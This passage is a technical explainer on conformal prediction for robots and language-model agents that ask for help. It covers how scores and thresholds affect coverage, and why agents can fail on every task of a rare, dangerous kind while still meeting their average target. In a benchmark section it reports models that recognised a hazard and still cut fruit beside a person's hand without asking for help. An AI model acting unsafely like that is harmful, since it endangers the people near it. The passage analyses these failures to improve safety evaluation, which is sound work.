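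The proposed explanation is that a model needs larger sets to reach the same coverage on a group that is difficult for it, and people do worse with larger sets. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set size across groups instead of coverage. That advice suits a person who sees every set, but it could be dangerous for an agent that acts alone when the set contains one option, because shrinking the sets for difficult tasks would produce more unassisted errors. The finding still matters to a designer who raises coverage on dangerous tasks, because the helper will get larger sets for those tasks and may choose from them less accurately.

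One difficulty is that there is no agreed right way to use a prediction set. Hullman and colleagues call its optimal use "underdefined". With calibrated probabilities, a decision maker can weigh each option's chance of being right against the consequences of a mistake. A bare set shows only which options passed the threshold, so the decision maker has to choose how much weight to give each one.

Later work limits the harm the sets themselves can do. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) have a person propose a set of candidate answers, which the AI revises over several rounds of conversation. The user limits how often the AI may drop a correct answer the person proposed, and how often it may fail to add one the person missed. The algorithm adjusts its thresholds from one problem to the next, using the true answers as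 they become known.

The method needs no assumptions about how people behave. It kept both error rates within their limits in simulated medical diagnosis and in a picture-reasoning study with human participants, and changing the limits shifted people's accuracy predictably. But the limits apply to the AI's sets, not to the person's final choice, so h still has to be measured.

### Requests that don't lead to recovery

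An agent may fail a task even after receiving a correct answer. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, which take both images and text as input, on 23 simulated robot tasks. Many of the tasks involved a hazard, such as a power strip next to a plant that needed watering. The models, rather than a conformal threshold, determined when to request help, and each request triggered a predefined intervention in the simulator.

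In one task, the robot had to cut fruit with a person's hand nearby. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised the hazard in all 100 trials. It cut the fruit without asking in 12 of them, and all 12 ended unsafely. It asked for help in the other 88, then finished safely in 80 and didn't complete the task in 8. The simulated helper could not choose a wrong option, so those 8 failures would add to the ε + h·r bound even with h = 0.

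GPT-4o made 168 requests for help, and 80 of them were repeats within the same trial. The repeats came from 28 trials, 20 of which also included a failure to plan the arm's movement. In a separate task that involved putting down a knife, the model asked for help seven times in one trial, between failed attempts to grasp, place and plan, and never finished the task.

The smaller GPT-4o mini also recognised the hazard in all 100 fruit-cutting trials, but it never asked for help, and every trial ended unsafely. With a conformal rule, the model would no longer decide whether to ask, but that might not have helped here. If the model detects the hand and still assigns nearly all its probability to cutting the fruit, the prediction set contains only that action, and the robot cuts without asking.

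The benchmark also shows that the value of help is easy to misjudge. On electrical tasks, Alibaba's Qwen 7B model finished safely 16% of the time without the option to ask for help and 37% with it, even though it never asked. Something about the longer list of actions changed its behaviour. To measure what help contributes, an evaluator has to track what happens after actual requests. All five models date from 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems.

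### When none of the robot's actions will work

Asking for help repeatedly is of little use if the robot physically can't do what the person wants. With KnowNo, the person can supply a missing plan in words, but that won't help a robot that knows which hole a block belongs in and can't fit it there.

Yuan and colleagues designed Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering for this situation. The robot's controller, trained on human demonstrations, proposes ten candidate movements. A world model (a learned simulator) predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the predictions in sentences such as "Robot inserts the block into the back right hole." A second model then chooses the outcome that best matches the instruction, or "none of the above." The candidate outcomes are therefore ones the world model predicts the robot can produce, whereas KnowNo's candidates are plans the robot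 may not be able to carry out.

Conformal prediction turns this model's probabilities into a set of options. The robot then acts, asks a question or, if only "none of the above" remains, hands control to a person. The person's corrections train a small add-on to the controller. This changes how the robot moves, so the team then recalibrates the system.

The model has to recognise when no candidate will do, and with a simple prompt it often doesn't. Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten candidates use the right-hand hole. The model tends to pick that hole, ignoring the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and judge the candidates against each one. No candidate fits a left-handed user, so "none of the above" gets some of the probability.

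They also calibrate the set to include every acceptable option, so a helper who prefers the model's second choice will usually find it there. However, the calibration runs still follow one course of action through each task.

The system was tested on a physical arm with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions per task and a target of 85%. The table shows how often the robot completed the task.

| Task and instruction | Uncalibrated model | Calibrated, with questions | After learning from corrections |
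|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin, clear | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Cup into a bin, ambiguous | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Block into a hole, clear | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Block into a hole, ambiguous | 40% | 55% | 70% |

Questions helped most when the instruction was ambiguous, and learning from corrections improved results further on both tasks. In the cup task, human input made up 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will. Each cell had only 20 trials, so a difference of 5 percentage points is a single trial.

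The formal guarantee covers whether the set contains the right options, including "none of the above" when no movement will work. So asking a person to take over can count as a correct decision even though the robot hasn't completed the task. The guarantee also assumes that the world model's predictions come true and are described accurately. After learning from corrections, the robot completed 85% of the cup trials overall but about 73% of the block trials. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the world model's difficulty simulating precise contact between objects.

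## What does the choice of score change, if not the guarantee?

Every threshold so far has come from the same nonconformity score, 1 minus the model's probability. The proof by ranks works for any score fixed before calibration, so a designer could replace the language model with a random number generator and still guarantee 85% coverage. The score determines how many options stay in the prediction set, how often the agent asks for help, and which tasks account for the allowed failures.

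The requirement that the score stay fixed applies to everything that goes into it, including the prompt. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes language models that often drop a correct answer when several other models all give the same wrong one. Seeing those answers changes the model's probabilities even though the question is the same as in calibration, so the old threshold no longer guarantees coverage.

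### A robot with a random score

Suppose the program ignores the scene and gives each of the five options its own random score between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.15 and with a large calibration set, q̂ is about 0.85, so each option stays on the list with probability 0.85. The right option is therefore on the list for 85% of tasks, as promised, and missing from the list the robot shows the person on the other 15%. But exactly one option remains on only about 0.2% of tasks, so the robot asks for help on almost every task.

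Another random score makes the robot more dangerous. The program picks one option at random and scores it 0, then gives the other four the same random number between 0 and 1. The picked option is right on a fifth of tasks, so q̂ settles at 0.8125, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8125 = 0.85. When the shared number is below q̂, the robot keeps all five options and asks for help. On the other 18.75% of tasks, it keeps only the picked option and carries it out. That option is wrong four times in five, so the robot acts wrongly without asking on 15% of all tasks.

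Both robots have 85% coverage, and neither is more likely to ask about two bowls than about a single apple. More generally, the guarantee always holds, but the sets are useful only if the scores track how wrong the model is, so that easy inputs get small sets and hard ones get large sets (Angelopoulos and Bates, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021).

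### Three scores for one request

Write p(y) for the model's probability for option y. KnowNo's score is

s(y) = 1 − p(y).

*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) shows when its method produces the smallest possible sets.

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, proposed a score now known as adaptive prediction sets. The program ranks the options from most to least probable and adds up probability down the list:

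s(y) = (total probability of the options ranked above y) + u·p(y),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each task to smooth the jumps between options. This is close to the Simple Set method from KnowNo's experiments, but with a calibrated cut-off. If the model's probabilities are true, the right option's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, on easy and hard tasks alike. One threshold is then equally strict for all of them.

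With hundreds of possible answers, the order of the unlikely ones is mostly noise, and adaptive sets can grow very long. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, therefore added a penalty for low-ranked options:

s(y) = (adaptive score) + λ·max(0, rank of y − k).

The designer chooses the size of the penalty, λ, and the number of top options that escape it, k.

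Suppose an agent is asked to "put the soda in the drawer", and there are a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers. The probabilities below are made up, and the scores use u = 1, λ = 0.1 and k = 1.

| Option | Probability | One minus probability | Adaptive | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke, top drawer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sprite, top drawer | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Coke, middle drawer | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
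| Sprite, middle drawer | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Each score needs its own threshold, which depends on the robot's other tasks. Suppose a fifth of requests are as vague as this one. The rest are clear, and for those the model gives 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Suppose also that these probabilities are exactly right, the calibration set is very large, and ε = 0.15.

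| Score | q̂ | Options kept for a vague request | Coverage, clear requests | Coverage, vague requests | Robot asks | Unassisted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus probability | 0.50 | 1 | 97% | 50% | never | 12.4% |
| Adaptive, random u | 0.85 | 2 or 3 | 85% | 85% | 30% | 2.1% |
| Adaptive, u = 1 | 0.97 | 3 | 97% | 95% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Regularised, random u | 0.87 | 1 or 2 | 87% | 77% | 26% | 3.2% |

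All four robots meet the 85% target, but the one using KnowNo's score never asks for help and gets half of the vague requests wrong. Romano and colleagues had warned that using one probability threshold for both easy and hard cases can cover the hard ones badly, even when the model's probabilities are correct.

The adaptive score with random u equalises coverage partly by lowering it to 85% on clear requests. To do this, it leaves the prediction set empty on about an eighth of them, and the robot asks a needless question each time. For this reason, Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that equal coverage in every situation is the wrong goal when the right answer is nearly certain. Setting u = 1 removes the empty sets. Coverage then exceeds the target, but the robot asks about every vague request and no clear one, which is what its owner would want.

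### The smallest average set

KnowNo's score keeps every option above a single probability threshold. Sadinle and colleagues proved that this gives the smallest average set for a given overall coverage if the model's probabilities are true. Adding an option makes a task's set larger by one and raises that task's coverage by the option's probability. The smallest average set therefore comes from taking the most probable options first, whichever tasks they belong to, until overall coverage reaches 85%. In the example above, this gives an average of 1.0 options per task, compared with about 1.2 for the adaptive score with random u.

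Ren and colleagues use this theorem to argue that KnowNo keeps human help to a minimum, but the theorem is about the average number of options in a set, and the person's time depends at least as much on the number of questions. Two tasks with two options each have an average set size of 2 and need two questions, while one task with a single option and another with four have an average of 2.5 and need only one question. In the kitchen experiment, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L reduced the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the robot still needed help on 67% of tasks because the change mainly removed sets of three and four options. Ren and colleagues suggest that future methods could maximise the number of single-option sets instead.

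The theorem also assumes that the model's probabilities are true. When a model is confidently wrong, it gives the right option a tiny probability, so a rule that takes the most probable options first will reach that option last. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured the effect on 20,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels. They calibrated one image classifier to 90% coverage with each score, then sorted the photographs by the rank the classifier gave the right label.

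| Rank of the right label | Photographs | One minus probability: coverage | Average set | Adaptive: coverage | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,668 | 100% | 1.5 | 95% | 5.2 |
| 2–3 | 2,578 | 81% | 2.6 | 78% | 15.7 |
| 4–6 | 717 | 23% | 3.0 | 68% | 31.7 |
| 7–10 | 334 | 0% | 2.9 | 63% | 41.0 |
| 11–100 | 622 | 0% | 2.7 | 55% | 57.8 |
| 101–1,000 | 81 | 0% | 2.4 | 23% | 96.7 |

With one minus probability as the score, the average set held only 1.76 labels, but the sets almost never contained the right label when the classifier ranked it seventh or lower. Those photographs make up 5% of the total, which is about half of the 10% that the target allows the sets to miss. The sets were slightly smaller on the photographs where the classifier was most wrong, so set size did not help identify those errors. The adaptive score covered more than half of the photographs whose right label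 ranked between 7 and 100, but few people would read a list of 40 or 50 labels. With a light penalty, the regularised score matched the adaptive score's coverage down to rank 10, with sets a quarter to two-fifths smaller.

A robot choosing among five options can't produce a list of 40, so its helper would have less to read with the adaptive score. But *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* reports that this score degenerates on questions with four options. This can happen, for example, when a model gives 0.999 to its first choice on most tasks. With u = 1, most right answers then score 0.999, the threshold is at least that high, and the list for a vague request includes nearly every option.

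### Sentence probabilities, letters and drawers

Ren and colleagues tested how much KnowNo's multiple-choice format contributes by replacing the letter probabilities with each of two scores based on whole sentences. One was the raw probability of the sentence describing the plan, and the other was perplexity, which averages over the sentence's tokens so that long plans aren't penalised. They calibrated all three scores to the same 85% target in the simulated block-and-bowl tasks.

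| Vague about | Help, letters | Help, raw sentence probability | Help, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the object is | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Where to put it | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| How many to move | 79% | 100% | 100% |

On the tasks with vague numbers, both sentence scores left an average of 4.06 options in the set, close to the 4.25 that would be needed with a useless score. The plans varied most in length on these tasks ("put yellow bowl and blue bowl..." against "put yellow bowl and blue bowl and green bowl..."), which suggests length bias, although perplexity corrects for length and did no better. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence is also more accurate in the multiple-choice format.

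Scoring options by their letters introduces its own bias. GPT-3.5, for example, favors D and E, which pushed the help rate in the kitchen tasks up to 86%. Calibration can correct for this bias because the program shuffles the options, so the right answer is A or B as often in calibration as in use. The model gives those right answers low probabilities, which raises q̂ enough that the robot keeps extra options to make up for the bias.

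The bias towards top drawers is harder for calibration to compensate for, because it depends on what the request says. When the robot put the Coke in the top drawer without asking, the score had removed a real ambiguity. Suppose the model always favoured one reading of a spatially vague request, and that reading was right half the time. These requests were one of seven equally common kinds in the kitchen experiment, so the robot would fail on about 7% of all tasks. Because 15% is allowed, calibration could leave q̂ too low to keep the second reading, even though the robot failed on half of the spatially vague requests.

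### Models that don't reveal their probabilities

KnowNo needs the probability of each letter, which many commercial models don't provide. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) treats all leading models as closed in this sense, and notes that conformal methods still need some confidence score as input. The usual substitute for these probabilities is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

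*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) scores an answer as one minus the fraction of samples in which it appears. Suppose a model answers a four-option question 16 times and gives A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The scores are 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B, and about 0.94 for C and D. With a threshold of q̂ = 0.50, only A survives and the system returns it. With q̂ = 0.80, A and B survive, and the system passes the question to a larger model. If the largest model also fails to narrow the set to one answer, the system returns the most frequent answer without a guarantee, whereas a help-seeking agent would ask a person.

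Counting how often a model gives each answer can work about as well as reading its probabilities. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (Yang and Liu, 2025) compares uncertainty measures based on each, using 20 samples per question from six small open models. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a right one 67% of the time with counts and 66% with probabilities. Guessing would give 50%, so neither measure separated right from wrong answers well. The similar results are unsurprising because each answer was a single letter, and the counts were a noisy estimate of the same probabilities.

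An option that never appears in the samples scores 1, no matter how many samples the program draws. A threshold high enough to include that option includes every other option too. If the right answer is missing from the samples on more than about 15% of calibration tasks, a robot with an 85% target has to keep all its options and ask for help every time. KnowNo's ensemble baseline, which counted how often each option's letter came up in 20 runs, has the same weakness.

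When answers are free text, there is no complete list of possible answers, so the candidates are only those the model produced. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) notes that a finite number of samples limits how low the error rate can go. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, orders the model's sampled answers from most to least frequent and scores each calibration question by the rank of the right answer. Coverage then falls short of the target only when the model can't produce the right answer to some questions at all. This shortfall is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the set can grow until it contains every possible answer.

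Mouzouni shows that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer look more certain. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins a vote of 5 samples about 68% of the time and a vote of 101 samples about 98% of the time.

With free text, one must also decide which answers count as the same. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) describes a score that combines how often a response appears with how similar it is to the most frequent one. Other methods group responses by meaning and measure how widely they spread across the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) calibrates a score of this type to decide whether a model should answer or abstain.

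Prompting the model to give its confidence in words or as a percentage takes less computation. A designer can calibrate these responses like any other score, but they may be too coarse to be useful. If a model outputs "95%" for most of its answers, right or wrong, the threshold has to keep or drop all of those answers together. The KnowNo baseline that prompted the model for "certain" or "uncertain" is the extreme case, with only two possible values. Fine-tuning can make stated confidence more accurate, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models lack.

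## Why can an agent that meets its target fail on every task of a rare, dangerous kind?

Whichever score the designer chooses, calibration controls only one number, the share of all tasks on which the prediction set misses the right action. That number mixes together every kind of task the agent meets. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the frequencies of the different kinds, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the failure rates within them, counting every miss as a failure. The promise is then

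w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + … ≤ ε.

Each kind of task contributes to the agent's overall failure rate in proportion to its share of all tasks. A kind that makes up one task in a hundred adds only a hundredth of its own failure rate, so a small improvement on common tasks can offset failure on every task of that rare kind.

### The limit on a single kind

No term in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed ε. For a kind with frequency w and failure rate f, this means that w·f ≤ ε, or

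f ≤ ε/w.

With ε = 0.15, the agent can fail on at most a quarter of the tasks of a kind that makes up 60% of the total, and on at most half of a kind that makes up 30%. If a kind's share w is 15% or less, the bound ε/w is at least 1, so the guarantee allows the agent to fail on every task of that kind. Calibration doesn't tighten this bound, because the procedure ranks the N scores without using the kind of task each one came from, so all the allowed failures can fall in one kind.

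*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%. By the bound above, this can happen only if patients under 25 are at most 5% of the total, and a clinic could easily have so few young patients.

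### Seven kinds of kitchen request

In KnowNo's office kitchen, the instructions came from seven equally likely types. Some were clear, such as "Bring me a Coke", and others had several acceptable answers or left the location vague. One type was unsafe, such as being asked to put "the bowl" on the stove when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one.

Each type made up 1/7 of the tasks, or 14.3%, just under the 15% failure rate that the target allowed. A robot that got every unsafe instruction wrong and every other instruction right would succeed on 85.7% of tasks and so meet the 85% target.

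The guarantee permits such a failure, but the experiment doesn't show that one occurred. Ren and colleagues report the success rate only as an average over all seven types of instruction, so their results don't show how the robot did on the unsafe ones. The robot chose the right plan on 87% of tasks overall, but it would still have failed on 91% of the unsafe instructions if all its mistakes had been on those.

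A robot with a miss rate of about 11%, KnowNo's stricter working value, couldn't fail on every unsafe instruction, but it could fail on 77% of them. A home robot would also probably get a far smaller share of unsafe instructions than the experiment had. If they were one request in a hundred, even a robot with a 99% success rate could get all of them wrong.

### A robot that always gets the hazard wrong

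The arithmetic doesn't explain why an agent's failures would collect in one kind of task. A simple model shows how it can happen.

Suppose that 95% of a robot's tasks are routine. On these, the right option's nonconformity score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so the language model gives the right option a probability of at least 0.2. The other 5% are hazardous, and on every one of them the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a wrong option and 0.1 to the right one, so the right option scores 0.9.

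Set ε = 0.1 and use a very large calibration set. The threshold q̂ is then the score that 90% of right options fall below. The hazardous tasks all score higher, so the whole 90% has to come from routine tasks:

0.95 × q̂/0.8 = 0.9, so q̂ ≈ 0.758.

An option therefore needs a probability of at least about 0.24 to stay in the prediction set. On routine tasks, coverage is 0.758/0.8, or 94.7%. On hazardous tasks, the prediction set always drops the right option and keeps only the wrong one, so the robot carries out the wrong option without asking. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 94.7%, which is the promised 90%. Hazardous tasks make up 5% of the robot's tasks and half of its failures.

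We can work out how often the robot asks for help if we also assume that, on routine tasks, the rest of the probability goes to a single wrong option.

| ε | Probability an option needs | Coverage, routine tasks | Coverage, hazardous tasks | Robot asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.28 | 89.5% | 0% | 51% of tasks |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 94.7% | 0% | 61% of tasks |
| 0.06 | 0.21 | 98.9% | 0% | 69% of tasks |
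| 0.04 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 88% of tasks |

Lowering ε from 0.15 to 0.06 cuts the overall failure rate by 60% and makes the robot ask for help more often. All of the improvement is on routine tasks, though the robot's owner might reasonably think it had become safer.

Coverage of hazardous tasks changes only when ε drops below 0.05. Routine tasks alone can't provide more than 95% coverage, so the threshold then has to jump from 0.8 to 0.9 to cover the hazardous ones. This raises the share of tasks on which the robot asks for help from 71% to 88%. Of that 17-point increase, 5 points are hazardous tasks and 12 are routine tasks that the robot would have done correctly on its own.

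The jump is larger if the model is more confidently wrong. If the model had given the right option on hazardous tasks a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the set would include every option with a probability of at least 0.001, and the robot would ask about more than 99% of tasks.

Collecting more calibration data from the same mix of tasks makes this failure more likely. With only 19 calibration tasks and ε = 0.1, q̂ is the second-largest score, so it reaches 0.9 if at least two of the tasks are hazardous. This has a 25% chance of happening, and the robot would then ask about every hazard. The chance falls to 3% with 100 calibration tasks and to about one in 30,000 with 400. A larger set more reliably gives the threshold that meets the target, and in this model that threshold excludes the right answer to every hazardous task.

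### Why the same failure keeps happening

The robot in this example fails on all seven hazardous tasks because nothing changes between attempts. Each time, the language model gives the wrong action the same high probability, and the program applies the same threshold. Any other robot with the same language model and threshold would make the same mistake. If the robot instead had an independent 10% chance of failing on each task, it would fail on all seven only about once in ten million times.

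An owner who monitors only the average success rate is unlikely to notice that an agent fails on every task of a rare, dangerous kind. Suppose a robot handles 20 requests a day, 1% of them hazardous, and fails on about 10% of requests overall. If its failure rate on hazardous requests went from zero to 100%, its overall failure rate would rise by only one percentage point. Random variation would obscure that change until the robot had handled about 3,600 requests, when one percentage point would be twice the standard deviation of the observed rate. That would take six months and include about 36 hazardous failures. Even then, the owner would have no reason to act if the overall rate was still within the target.

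Someone who reads the individual failures might spot the pattern much sooner, especially if one of them damages the microwave, but the statistical guarantee doesn't include that review.

### How strict would the target have to be?

A designer can use the ε/w bound in reverse, by choosing an overall target strict enough to protect a rare kind. Suppose that a dangerous kind makes up 1% of tasks and that the designer will accept failure on at most 5% of them. Then ε/0.01 must be at most 0.05, so

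ε ≤ 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

This is an overall success rate of 99.95%. To guarantee that rate on average over calibration sets, the agent needs at least 1/0.0005 − 1 = 1,999 calibration examples. To be 99% confident that the rate holds for one particular calibration set, it needs 9,209.

Barber and colleagues prove the general version of this result and consider it an unsatisfactory solution. In their example, guaranteeing 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population requires 99.5% coverage overall, which generally makes the predictions too wide to be useful. A help-seeking agent would have to ask more questions to meet the stricter target, especially if it is calibrated on the minimum of 1,999 examples, because one bad calibration score can then make it ask about almost everything.

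This approach also makes poor use of the data, because only about 20 of the 1,999 examples would be of the dangerous kind. If the designer could name that kind in advance and calibrate on it separately, 19 examples of it would be enough for the same 5% limit on average. Guarantees for separate groups are based on this idea.

### Do rare tasks look uncertain to the model?

The worked model assumes that the language model is confident on the tasks it gets wrong. A defender of the method could reply that this is unusual, because the model's probabilities often spread across several options when a task is unfamiliar. The prediction set then holds more than one option, so the robot asks for help. The rare tasks would therefore get the most human attention, even though the guarantee doesn't require it.

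There is good evidence that uncertainty often works this way. In simulation, KnowNo asked for help far more often when a position or number was vague than when only an object's name was vague. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models on medical exam questions. The better one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, got 44% of the English questions wrong overall, but only 10% wrong in the fifth where it was most confident.

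Prediction sets can also adapt well when a model is unsure of the right answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that predicts a set of possible next pieces of text. Coverage was 91.3% where the language model gave the correct piece a probability above 0.5, and 88.1% where it gave it 0.1 or less. The average set grew from 2.1 candidates to 7.2 to maintain this coverage. An agent with sets like these would ask for help in many cases where its first choice was wrong.

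But the same medical questions also show the limits of the reply. Qwen gave one answer more than 99% probability on 69% of the English questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. This means it gave a wrong answer more than 99% probability on nearly a quarter of all the English questions. The other model, Jais, had been adapted for Arabic, but its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. It got 54% wrong on the fifth of Arabic questions where its confidence was highest, compared with 69% overall. Both are small models from 2024, so current systems would make far fewer mistakes on these questions. The results are still evidence that a model's confidence can be better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones and yet be very high for many of the wrong ones.

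Research on false claims in generated text tests more directly whether uncertainty estimates protect rare cases. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced a filter that removes a language model's lowest-confidence claims, using a threshold calibrated on examples. They warned that accuracy for any one subject area or user could differ significantly from the target. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès tried the filter on short biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote of people with Wikipedia pages. They sorted the people by how many views their pages had received in a month, as a rough guide to how much the model's training data would have included about them.

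GPT-3.5 was less certain about obscure people, but not enough to offset its extra errors. The filtered biographies were still substantially less likely to be accurate for people who were probably rare in the training data. People with fewer than 100 page views made up only 1.5% of the dataset, so a 90% guarantee would place no limit on the failure rate for them. Cherian and colleagues warn that calibrating only for the average risks systematically worse performance on the most safety-critical examples, though their experiments measured accuracy by topic, not by danger.

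The reply is strongest for ambiguous tasks. If "the bowl" could mean either of two bowls and the model detects this, it will probably divide its probability between them. The reply is much weaker for tasks on which the model has a fact wrong, for example if it treats a particular metal bowl as safe in a microwave. Nothing then leads the model to divide its probability, and if such tasks are rare, the mistake is less likely to affect the threshold. Whether a dangerous kind of task falls into this category depends on the model and the task, so the designer has to test it.

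### Coverage by topic, difficulty and class

Several recent studies have measured how much coverage varies across groups of inputs to language models and image classifiers. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, drew several answers to each question from a language model and used one threshold to decide which to keep. They grouped the questions by difficulty, which they judged mainly from a second model's scores for the answers. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, measured coverage separately for 300 of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. The table also includes Mariya's results for Qwen by medical subject.

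| Study | Data | Groups compared | Target | Overall coverage | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariya | English medical questions | subjects | 90% | 90.5% | 81% |
| Mariya | Arabic medical questions | subjects | 90% | 90.1% | 78% |
| Ye and colleagues | trivia questions | two groups | 80% | 80.0% | 65% |
| Ye and colleagues | school mathematics | five difficulty levels | 95% | 95.1% | 80% |
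| Octadion and colleagues | photographs | kinds of object | 90% | about 90% | 66% |

In every row, the failure rate in the worst group is well above the overall rate. On the mathematics problems, it is about four times as high. Each difficulty level held a fifth of those problems, so the worst level accounted for roughly four-fifths of all the misses. Its measured failure rate was 20%, close to the 25% maximum under the ε/w bound.

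Some of the spread between subjects is noise. In Mariya's study, the English subject with the lowest coverage was microbiology, which had only 74 questions, and the lowest of many small groups will often look bad by chance. Chance does not easily explain the shortfall of 12 percentage points in surgery, the lowest Arabic subject, which had 128 questions. Mariya describes the figures for individual subjects as exploratory.

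None of these groups comes close to total failure. One reason may be that the groups are broad. "Surgery" includes many different questions, and a model could get one narrow type wrong every time while doing well on the rest. The dangerous kinds of task that would worry a robot's owner, such as putting metal in a microwave, are more like one of these narrow types than a whole subject.

Narrower and rarer groups have shown much worse coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) used a collection of plant photographs with thousands of pictures of some species and only a handful of others. With a 90% target, coverage was below 50% for 421 of the 1,081 species. Anyone who saw only the averages would have thought the result excellent, because the average prediction set held just 1.57 species. By the ε/w bound, the 421 species together can make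 up no more than about a fifth of the photographs.

The cause was close to the one in the worked model. The classifier consistently gave rare species probabilities near zero, so a threshold set mostly by common species excluded them. Most of the threatened species in the collection were rare, so the method often left out the plants that conservationists most need to find. The count of 421 is approximate because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test photographs. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which standard methods cover common classes more often than the target and rare classes less often.

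Rarity isn't the only cause of poor coverage. ImageNet has similar numbers of photographs of each kind of object, yet coverage for one type of audio equipment was only 66%. The classifier's internal representation of it was closest to those of other audio equipment, which suggests that the classifier confused them. Octadion and colleagues also found that how common a class was did not help predict whether it needed a looser threshold. This is weak evidence about rare tasks, because ImageNet has few truly rare classes, but it does mean that a designer can't find the badly covered kinds just by listing the uncommon ones.

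*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) reports substantial under-coverage for small language-model classifiers on hard or minority classes, such as yes-or-no questions where the answer was "false". Calibrating each class separately reduced the under-coverage but didn't eliminate it. The exchangeability assumption also failed in some of these tests, so averaging coverage across classes explains only part of the shortfall.

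These studies measured coverage, not what an agent would have done. Low coverage on a dangerous kind of task is a warning that the agent may make errors without asking for help, but the designer still has to count how many of the misses are singletons.

Even measuring coverage is hard for rare kinds of task. Octadion and colleagues tested how many examples of each class an evaluation needs before it can detect an improvement in the worst-covered class. With fewer than about 35 per class, the evaluation couldn't detect an improvement even from an idealised method that had access to the test answers. In the plant collection, the typical species had three examples. If a dangerous kind makes up 1% of a robot's tasks, its designer would need to record about 3,500 tasks from normal use to get 35 examples. If the robot handled all 35 correctly, the designer could be 95% confident only that its failure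 rate on that kind was below about 8%.

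## How often is the agent wrong when it acts without asking?

The coverage guarantee doesn't directly limit how often a robot is wrong when it acts without asking, such as when it puts a bowl in the microwave. The guarantee is an average over all tasks, including the many on which the robot stops to ask.

### The bound on unassisted errors

Let a be the share of tasks that the agent does alone. As before, u is the share of all tasks that end in an unassisted error, and it is at most ε. The error rate among the agent's unprompted actions is u/a, so

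error rate when acting alone ≤ ε/a.

The ε/w bound for a rare kind of task also applies to the tasks the agent does without asking. If ε = 0.15 and the agent does 22.5% of its tasks without asking, the bound is 0.15/0.225, or 67%. The agent could therefore be wrong on two thirds of those tasks and still meet its 85% coverage guarantee.

| Robot (target 85%) | Tasks done alone | Highest error rate allowed among them |
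|---|---|---|
| KnowNo in simulation, vague object names | 82% | 18% |
| KnowNo in the kitchen, PaLM 2-L | 33% | 45% |
| KnowNo in a later kitchen test, GPT-4 Turbo | 22.5% | 67% |
| KnowNo in the kitchen, GPT-3.5 | 14% | no limit |

The limit gets weaker as the robot asks more questions. The robot does fewer tasks alone, but the guarantee still allows 15 misses per hundred tasks overall. In the last row, the robot does only 14 tasks in a hundred alone, and it could get all 14 wrong without violating the guarantee.

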